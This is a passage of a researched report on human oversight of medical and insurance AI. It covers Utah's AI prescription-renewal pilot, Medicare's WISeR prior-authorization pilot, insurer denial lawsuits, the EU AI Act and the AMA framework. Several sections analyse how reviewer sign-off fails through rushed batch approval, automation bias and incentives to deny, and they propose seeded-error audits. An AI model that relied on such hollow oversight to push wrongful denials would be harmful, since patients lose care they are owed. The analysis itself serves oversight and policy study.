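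Other physicians' groups objected. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The American Medical Association warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also quotes a physician who often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months.

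### Judging a renewal without the full record

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, examines what information the agent and its reviewers can't see. A dispensing history shows which drugs the patient collected and when. A full medical record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, hospital discharge summaries and reactions to earlier drugs. The record may also show that a specialist stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing history.

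Suppose a man with diabetes asks to renew his metformin. He has collected it on time for years, feels well and mentions no new illness. A blood test last month showed that his kidneys are failing, which can make metformin dangerous, but he has not heard or did not understand the result. The agent recommends a renewal. The physician reads the same dispensing history and answers, and agrees. A second physician would probably agree. The agreement rate would then be 100%, even though all three were wrong to support the renewal.

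Neither more careful reading nor a larger panel can solve this problem. In the state's results, physicians agreed that a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered, so the 91% largely measures whether the agent drew reasonable conclusions from its own interview. When physicians asked for confirmatory laboratory results, they were objecting to the limits of that information.

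The office argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than this. Physicians covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office also points to the harm caused by missed medication, which researchers have associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

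This is a fair reason not to compare the agent with an ideal physician who has read everything. If a patient would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, an imperfect renewal may well be safer. But the office concedes that its comparison is incomplete. A physician in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also accepts that missing information does the most harm in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

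The memorandum is less convincing when it argues that the drug list has already removed most of the danger. It says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but the list in the agreement includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. Elsewhere, the memorandum says kidney function is relevant to metformin and recommends having current laboratory values before renewing blood thinners.

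The office considered three options. The strictest would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. The office worried that such a rule would shut out people the pilot is meant to help, citing a 2023 figure from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The loosest option was to change nothing.

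It recommended the middle option, which requires Doctronic to suggest, on the patient's first or second visit, sharing records or booking the free appointment. Patients who decline both can still get a renewal, and Doctronic records their reasons. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, and the recorded reasons will show why records are hard to obtain. But when a patient declines, the reviewer knows no more than before, and the patients who decline may be the ones with the least complete histories.

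### Stricter rules for riskier drugs

For some drugs, the memorandum went further:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list, and the office applied the same reasoning to similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting, would require questions about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that, with current laboratory values on file.
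- **Prednisone and similar steroids** would lose automatic renewal for short courses. Long-term users of prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These rules rely less on a reviewer noticing something. A physician who approves renewals all day may forget to ask about black stools, which can mean bleeding in the stomach, but a fixed list of questions always includes it. A missing laboratory value stops the renewal even if no one thinks to look for it. A patient who has not noticed any bleeding would still pass the questions, but the scheduled visits and tests provide a second chance to find it.

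The state's undated slides list "one drug removed" among changes to the pilot, along with better access to records and a clearer process for certain drugs. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. The two accounts may cover different periods, because the office had also removed several drugs before the launch.

The memorandum also dealt with who pays when the agent and the reviewer both miss something. Doctronic had told the press that its malpractice insurance held the AI to the same standard as a physician. In its terms of service, however, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient paid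 for more than 50 renewals in six months.

The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver. For renewals in the pilot, it also proposed dropping the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. The slides list updated terms among the changes. Liability affects the quality of review as well as compensation, because a company that has to pay for missed errors has a stronger reason to give its reviewers time to find them.

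### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic's pilot moved more slowly than its design suggested. Fierce Healthcare reports that it was still in phase one about seven months after it began. The initial 12-month agreement runs to late October 2026, and the state can extend it once, by up to a year. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

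Utah has also approved other agents. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new pilots: one for first prescriptions of acne treatments, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. Nolla Health's acne agent costs patients from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Bruce's later article, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026), also names pilots by Legion and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

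A first prescription is harder for a human to review than a renewal. When Doctronic's agent renews a drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug and dose, and the patient has usually taken it without serious harm. An agent that writes the first prescription has to get all of this right itself, and its reviewer can't compare the dose with an earlier label or ask whether the drug has worked. Acne is a sensible place to start because mistakes are usually less dangerous than with heart disease. But some acne drugs can seriously harm a fetus, so failing to ask about pregnancy could matter more than anything else in the interview.

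In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) called the original pilot a measured step but warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. The new pilots give officials more agents to watch while there is still little evidence on the first one, though they aren't quite what she described, because they have their own approvals. In its slides, the state mentions about 40 further proposals and asks the medical board to help evaluate them.

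## Clinician sign-off on insurance denials recommended by AI

In health insurance, the worst mistake is usually a refusal to pay for treatment that the plan should have covered, whereas in Utah's pilot it is a renewal that the agent should have refused. Insurers make many coverage decisions through prior authorization, in which a doctor asks before treatment whether the insurer will pay. The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and procedure, along with notes and scans, and the insurer compares them with its coverage rules.

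Software can approve a request that plainly meets the rules. Other requests go to a clinician who works for the insurer or its contractor and decides whether to refuse them. The catch rate here is the share of unjustified refusals that this clinician reverses before the insurer sends its decision.

This arrangement is unusually visible to the public in a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), mostly because of a lawsuit. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people 65 or older or with disabilities, rarely required prior authorization before 2026. Since January 2026, private companies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have used AI to screen requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 207,500 people in those states received one of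 these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every denial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes that little is known about how the contractors' algorithms work. Some of these algorithms may not be language models, let alone agents.

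### The path of a request

Suppose a woman in Ohio needs a steroid injection for back pain. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes what happens next:

1. Her clinic sends the request to the contractor, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims.
2. The contractor screens the request. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible.
3. If the contractor is inclined to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case. The clinic should normally have a decision within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger her.
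4. After a refusal, the clinic can add evidence and resubmit as often as it likes. It can also ask for a peer-to-peer review, in which her doctor discusses the case with the contractor. The same deadlines apply.
5. If the contractor still refuses, the clinic can give the injection anyway, after notifying her in writing that Medicare may not cover it. Once Medicare denies the claim, she or the clinic can appeal.

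The clinic could also skip the request and treat her, but the contractor would then review the claim before Medicare paid it.

She can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until she has had the injection. If she can't risk paying for it herself, her clinic can only resubmit and wait. The peer-to-peer conversation may not happen quickly either. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, relays Washington Post reporting on Arizona physicians who spent over an hour on the phone trying to arrange one, then waited weeks for it to take place.

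### Refusals and delays in the first three months

EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026), dated 29 January, asked CMS for records including its agreements with the contractors and any tests of the software for accuracy or bias. EFF sued on 25 March, alleging that CMS had not answered, and CMS has since released records in batches. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), written for EFF, describes about 1,000 pages of them. Two contractors alone refused more than 20,000 prior authorization requests in the first three months, and one such request went unanswered for 83 days.

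A later batch contains letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors, and Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* quotes from those letters. The table combines them with the Washington approval rate from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*; the Texas rates from Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*; and an Oklahoma complaint from Word & Brown's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

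| State and contractor | Early problem or result |
|---|---|
| Arizona, Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to providers or patients, according to CMS on 27 February |
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Website for requests, due on 5 January, still not working by 5 February |
| Washington, Virtix | Blank or incomplete decision letters; 47% of decisions to 30 March were approvals |
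| Texas, Cohere | About 62% of requests approved at first, 84% after a physician's review |
| Oklahoma, Humata | A radiology practice said reviewers asked for scans already in the file |

Many of these are administrative failures that clinician sign-off would not have prevented. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter called its problems technical and said they had not affected clinical review. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. Ohio providers still reported waiting weeks for answers, and one wrote that patients were crying in pain on the phone. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association in April that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight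 weeks just to get approved.

Virtix's denials are harder to attribute to a rushed start. CMS wrote to the company in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Wrong decisions are much harder to prove than late ones. The corrective action plan that CMS later required from Virtix was for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

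The Texas figures may be the closest thing to a published override rate. Of every 100 requests, 38 were not initially approved, and physician review seems to have led to the approval of 22 of those, or 58%. If the contractor's own clinicians approved them before any refusal went out, they were clearly not just accepting the software's recommendations. But the additional approvals may instead have come from clinics resubmitting with better paperwork, which would show little about the first reviewer. Even a true override rate of 58% would not show what share of wrongful refusals reviewers caught, because nobody has established how many of the remaining 16 refusals were justified. For comparison, Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 7.7% of 53 million requests in 2024, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. However,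 those requests covered a different mix of services, and CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspects overuse.

Patients received fewer of the targeted services. A research letter by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA* compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

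The drop also includes people whom no reviewer refused. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and some patients may have gone elsewhere. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had been driving two and a half hours each way for a quarterly injection. This year he spent ten hours on the road to get one, and he says he might go to Kansas for future treatment. A New Jersey physician said one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived.

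### Twenty thousand signatures

BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a patient, Magnuson, whose doctors requested a spinal injection three times and were refused each time. He says he then discovered that AI, not a person, had made the decision. Under CMS's rule, a clinician should have reviewed all three refusals. Magnuson could be right even if a clinician signed off on them, because the clinician may have confirmed the software's recommendation without considering his case.

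Reviewing 20,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take clinicians about 3,300 hours, or seven people working full time for the first 12 weeks. At one minute each, one clinician could finish in less than 12 weeks. CMS specifies who must review a refusal, but its published answers give no minimum review time, so either staffing level could satisfy the rule as described there. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, EFF argues that a human in the loop is "probably not enough" because the safeguard depends on whether reviewers have time to evaluate requests and authority to override the AI.

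Two earlier disputes, neither involving a language-model agent, show how each of those conditions might fail. The first concerns PxDx, software that Cigna used to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones the insurer covered for the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed off on denials of mismatched claims in batches, refusing more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

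Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it can't delay care because it runs after treatment. Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

The second dispute is about whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the model. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict, a statistical model, to estimate how long patients would need rehabilitation or nursing care after leaving hospital. STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. A reviewer under that pressure could read the whole file, recognise that the patient needed another two weeks, and still end the coverage.

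The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota that November, alleging that UnitedHealth let the predictions override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it helps staff plan care. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. The rulings in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases did not decide whether the allegations were true. According to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, a Senate investigation had separately raised the concern that predictive technology could increase automatic denials of costly care after hospital stays.

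Insurers can point to a log showing that a licensed clinician signed each denial. The times in the log can reveal a hurried review, since nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But if a case was open for ten minutes, the clinician may still not have reviewed it carefully, because they could have been doing something else. The Oklahoma practice's complaint is one supervisor's account, but it is more revealing, because a reviewer who asks for a scan that is already in the file has probably not looked through the file.

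A better test would use seeded errors. An auditor could slip requests into the queue that clearly meet the coverage rules but carry a recommendation to deny, then count how many of these requests the clinicians approve. If they approved only a third, their signatures on real denials would be weak evidence that those denials were correct.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Patients who appeal often win, and critics of AI screening treat this as evidence that the original decisions were bad. Truthout's *The Trump Administration Is Planning to Use AI to Deny Medicare Authorizations* gives figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023. Plans refused about 3.2 million of some 50 million requests, patients and providers appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. This gives three groups:

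| What happened to the refusal | Approximate number | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 306,000 | 9.6% |
| Appealed and upheld | 69,000 | 2.1% |
| Never appealed | 2,826,000 | 88.3% |

Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. Both extremes are unlikely. People with strong cases and determined doctors are more likely to appeal, so the 81.7% success rate of appeals is probably higher than the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. Some reversals also follow new evidence that the first reviewer did not have.

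A random sample avoids most of this problem. Truthout cites a federal review that sampled Medicare Advantage refusals and found that 13% should have been covered. That is less than a sixth of the success rate on appeal, but it amounts to about 416,000 of 3.2 million refusals. If all the successful appeals came from that group, about 110,000 wrongful refusals were never reversed.

The same caution applies to the best-known figure from the lawsuits. In a case against a large Medicare Advantage insurer, described by Mondaq, the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90% of denials were overturned on appeal. If few patients appealed, the error rate across all denials could be much lower, or it could still be very high. A small number of reversals isn't good evidence that an insurer's denials were correct, either. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*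 mentions an analysis in which patients appealed only 7% of denied claims and won two thirds of those appeals, so fewer than one denial in 20 was reversed.

Appeals probably reveal even less about WISeR, because a patient can appeal only after receiving the treatment and having the claim denied. Someone who stays in pain because the clinic could not get approval will not appear among the appeals.

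CMS also audits contractors' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, which should be more informative. A good audit would sample refusals at random and hide the contractor's decision from the auditor. Otherwise the auditor could repeat the first reviewer's mistake, much as a second physician in Utah can approve a renewal for the same bad reason as the first.

Appeal rates may also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that could write requests, decide them, appeal refusals and review the appeals, though the filings aren't evidence that anyone uses such a system. If clinics could appeal with little effort, reversals might rise sharply even if the quality of first decisions stayed the same.

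### What a refusal is worth to the contractor

WISeR contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS calculates the contractors' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". EFF puts the share at up to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25%, and quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

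This method counts a patient who avoided a useless procedure the same as one who gave up on a useful one. Medicare covers the review costs of the regional companies that normally process its claims, so those companies do not have the same stake in the outcome.

CMS responds that wrongful refusals cost the contractor money. The contractor loses its payment or has to return it when a claim succeeds on appeal, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. Audits feed into a quality score that can lower its pay, and CMS can end the contract of a company with a high error rate. These are real deterrents, but according to EFF, the released records show that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

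A hypothetical example shows how weak a penalty of that size could be. Suppose each refusal saves Medicare $1,000 and a contractor receives 20% of the savings, so it earns $200,000 from 1,000 correct refusals. It then adds some wrongful refusals, which lower its quality score and reduce its total pay by 10%. If 9.6% of the wrongful refusals are later reversed, as in the Medicare Advantage figures, each one still earns the contractor about $163 on average. Once it has added more than about 123 wrongful refusals, or roughly one in nine of all its refusals, the contractor earns more than it would have without them.

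The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing cases and the risk of losing the contract. Resubmissions may also reverse far more refusals than appeals do. If 58% of wrongful refusals were reversed, the contractor would need about 265 wrongful refusals to make up for the penalty. CMS could strengthen the deterrent considerably by making the cut larger or by paying for reviews regardless of the result.

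Careful review would often be cheap compared with these payments. KFF found that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a nerve stimulator service in 2024, so a refusal that stood could earn a contractor up to $3,440 at a 20% share. Ten minutes of a physician's time, at an assumed $200 an hour, costs about $33. But if the physician finds that the patient qualifies, the contractor loses the payment. Doctronic's physicians in Utah are in a similar position because their company benefits when they agree with its agent, although it is not paid for each agreement.

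None of this shows that money led any clinician to refuse a request, and reviewers may never see the payment formula. But the contractor chooses how many clinicians to hire, how many cases to give them and how to present the software's recommendation. Each choice can make reviewers catch a smaller share of the software's errors, even if nobody tells them to refuse more requests.

### The case for AI screening

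The best argument for AI screening is that most requests should be approved quickly. Medicare Advantage plans approved about 49 million requests in 2024. Clinicians spending two minutes on each would have needed 1.6 million hours, compared with about 136,000 hours for the refusals alone. If software can recognise the easy approvals, patients get answers sooner and clinicians can concentrate on the doubtful cases. According to CMS's summary of their commitments, insurers have pledged to give real-time approvals for most requests by 2027 and to have medical professionals review all clinical denials.

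Cohere, the Texas contractor, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". If so, it differs in an important way from a system that recommends refusals, because a mistaken approval costs Medicare money and may expose a patient to an unnecessary procedure but doesn't keep anyone from treatment.

Software of this kind can still influence refusals. A clinician who knows that it approves straightforward cases may assume something is wrong with any case it didn't approve. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, suggested categories misled even very experienced radiologists. Contractors could reduce the effect by sending reviewers some requests that the software would have approved, without marking them. This would also check the automatic approvals, which no clinician otherwise sees.

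CMS also argues that the selected services can hurt people who don't need them, through pain, bleeding or infection, and that some providers bill for them fraudulently. Paying such bills without review also fails patients. Spending on skin substitutes in traditional Medicare rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF, but KFF attributes most of the increase to higher prices, which prior authorization does not control. CMS separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes this year and expects the cut alone to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. Far more people receive the injections, and for those the case for WISeR depends on how many of the injections no longer given would have been useless.

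### State laws on individual review

California and Arizona have tried to outlaw mass sign-off. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also prohibits an AI tool from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients, which is close to what the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth did with nH Predict.

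Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial that rests on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Approving a batch of denials with one click would be hard to reconcile with that wording. A director who opens each file briefly and agrees with the software every time is a more difficult case, because a regulator would have to show that the director had not exercised independent judgement.

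Both laws are clearer than CMS's published description of WISeR about what a reviewer has to do. To enforce them, a regulator would need evidence beyond the signature, such as the time spent on each case, the documents the reviewer opened and how often each reviewer departed from the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who followed the recommendation in every one of thousands of cases would at least deserve a closer look.

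The state laws do not protect WISeR patients, because they cover state-regulated insurers and traditional Medicare is a federal programme. In Arizona, for example, people with state-regulated insurance have a right to the medical director's individual review, but retirees with traditional Medicare have to rely on CMS's own requirement.

### Congress and the future of the pilot

Democrats in Congress have tried to end WISeR several times. Their main opportunity came on 12 May 2026, when GAO concluded that the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. According to Hanson, GAO also found that WISeR's founding document in effect gave the contractors the power to decide some Medicare claims. GAO's conclusion concerned procedure and did not address the quality of the clinicians' reviews.

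It did allow opponents to seek a repeal vote that a Senate filibuster could not block. They introduced resolutions in both chambers on 20 May. On 16 July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up its version. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes it as a party-line vote.

In June, however, the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee adopted by voice vote an amendment to bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

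CMS plans to expand the WISeR pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists services that CMS could add in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport. The pilot now excludes emergency services and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. If CMS adds more urgent care, clinicians will have less time to review each refusal, and a patient may not be able to wait for a resubmission. CMS also intends to exempt providers whose requests it consistently approves, which would spare some patients the wait for a review.

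## Rules that require human oversight, and the case against relying on it

California and Arizona regulate who may refuse to pay for care. The European Union's AI Act applies much more broadly, to high-risk AI in healthcare and many other fields, and it places duties on both the companies that develop a system and the hospitals that use it.

### What developers and hospitals must do

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people who oversee it must be able to:

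- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort arriving patients by urgency. The nurse in charge should know if the agent is unreliable with small children. She should also be able to move a child up the queue and switch the agent off without losing track of who is waiting. Article 14 doesn't require her to approve every decision. An agent that acts alone while someone monitors it could comply if the risks are low enough.

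According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions.

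The requirement that reviewers have authority could matter in disputes like the one over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, because a reviewer pressured to follow a model's prediction arguably lacks the authority to override it.

### Which health systems the Act covers, and when

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect diagnostic tools, clinical decision support and patient triage software to count as high-risk. They place symptom checkers on hospital websites in a lower category, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI, and appointment scheduling lower still. A symptom checker and a triage agent may ask a patient the same questions, so the classification is likely to depend heavily on what the developer says the product is for.

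Much clinical AI also counts as a medical device and must meet the EU's device rules. Breaking the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

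- **2 December 2027** for standalone systems in listed fields, which include access to essential services;
- **2 August 2028** for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Many diagnostic tools will therefore get the later date. Both dates also apply to the hospital's own duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows. Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

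### No catch rate, time limit or caseload

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Article 26 expressly leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A hospital could give one trained and authorised clinician 300 AI recommendations to check in a day, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. A regulator could argue that the clinician lacks the "necessary support", but could not cite a numerical limit from either article.

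Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary in which van de Sande and colleagues name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The Act explicitly covers knowledge, authority and intervention. It doesn't mention time, though its term "support" could be read to include it.

The wording on automation bias is also weak. Developers must enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, and a hospital can document that awareness with a training certificate. The physicians in Lahore had such training and still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

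The Act does specify an amount of review for one technology, remote biometric identification. When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis.

There are reasonable arguments against a single figure. A caseload that suits X-ray software could be far too high for a triage agent. Regulators would also have had little evidence to base a figure on. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, a preprint on how this oversight has evolved, describes measures of its effectiveness as immature. But a law could require developers to test reviewers with planted errors and publish the share they catch, without setting a minimum. Hospitals could then compare how well reviewers catch each product's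 mistakes.

Technical standards may still supply some of the missing detail. The law firm CMS (unrelated to the US Medicare agency) lists late standards and guidance among the reasons for the postponement.

### The American Medical Association's four questions

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a non-binding framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, according to National Law Review, is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The framework allows oversight to change as the evidence, the risk or the technology changes.

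The framework has four questions. The table applies them to Doctronic's prescription agent in Utah, which the AMA's framework was not written to assess.

| Question | What a clinic should establish | Utah's renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | The task, intended use, patients and setting | Renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Performance, safety, benefit, uncertainty and fit with the patients, with stricter review where failure would do more harm | Company physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals; wrongly renewing a blood thinner could kill |
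| What may it do, and under what conditions? | Permitted actions, and the human or institutional oversight they need | No new drugs or dose changes; a physician approves each renewal in phase one |
| Who is responsible for risks and outcomes? | Each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm | The company's terms disclaimed malpractice liability until the state stepped in |

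The AMA recommends revisiting the second and third questions often. An agent could lose authority after a model update, or when a clinic starts using it for sicker patients. This is more flexible than a fixed schedule such as Utah's, under which review can be relaxed after a set number of patients.

But the framework, as National Law Review summarises it, sets no threshold either. A clinic has to decide how much evidence to require for each level of authority it gives an agent, and whether a record of reviewers agreeing with the agent counts as evidence.

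The AMA had sounded firmer earlier in the year. In June, it said its new policies ensured that AI supports physicians' judgement and does not replace it. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society insisted, in a framework they released in August, that doctors remain central to care. These positions fit with October's if a doctor can stay "in the loop" by supervising an agent's overall record, but are harder to reconcile with it if the phrase means that a doctor approves each action.

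### Why a doctor might accept advice she thinks is wrong

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, May 2026) argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she does and the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers from a late diagnosis and the doctor may be liable.

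This gives doctors a reason to agree with the tool even when they have no automation bias. Suppose the tool flags 100 lumps that a doctor considers harmless, and one of them is cancer. If she accepts every warning, 99 patients have an unnecessary biopsy, but few are likely to sue, because she acted on a warning. If she overrides every warning, she spares those 99 but misses one cancer, and the record shows that the software warned her. She may well order all 100 biopsies. Training her to spot the tool's errors wouldn't help, because she already considers these lumps harmless.

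The BMJ argument also rests on the premises that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention and often can't see how an algorithm reached its output. Yet they have to decide whether the output suits the patient and reliably catch the system's errors. Physicians in the portal-message simulation missed about two thirds of the errors, which gives some support to doubts that clinicians can do this.

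If responsibility falls on the wrong person, fixing that means moving some of it back to developers and hospitals. Applying the AMA's fourth question would do this in principle, although courts don't have to follow the AMA. A reviewer with one minute per case can do little to prevent harm, so she should bear little of the blame, and the organisation that set her caseload should bear more.

Some of the checking could also move away from the individual clinician. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, distinguishes between governance by central bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration, by the hospital, and by the individual clinician, who is left with a large amount of it. To decide how seriously to take a thyroid tool's warning, a doctor needs to know the tool's false-alarm rate. She can't measure that rate from one patient, but a central laboratory can measure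 it on thousands of scans.

Liability could also shift further towards doctors who ignore AI. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when a validated AI capability is established and accessible enough that patients can reasonably expect professionals to use it. Once a tool reaches that point, a doctor who overrides it may need a stronger justification. The paper also argues that oversight requires real competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence. A doctor who fears being sued for disagreeing with the AI is less able to judge independently.

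### Harms that one reviewer can't see

In June, *The Lancet* published *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues. According to Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who coordinates a global health information network, the viewpoint argues that human oversight of medical AI provides more symbolic reassurance than protection.

Abulibdeh and colleagues, like the BMJ, say that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question AI output properly. They add that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a huge scale, and that a single reviewer is badly placed to notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

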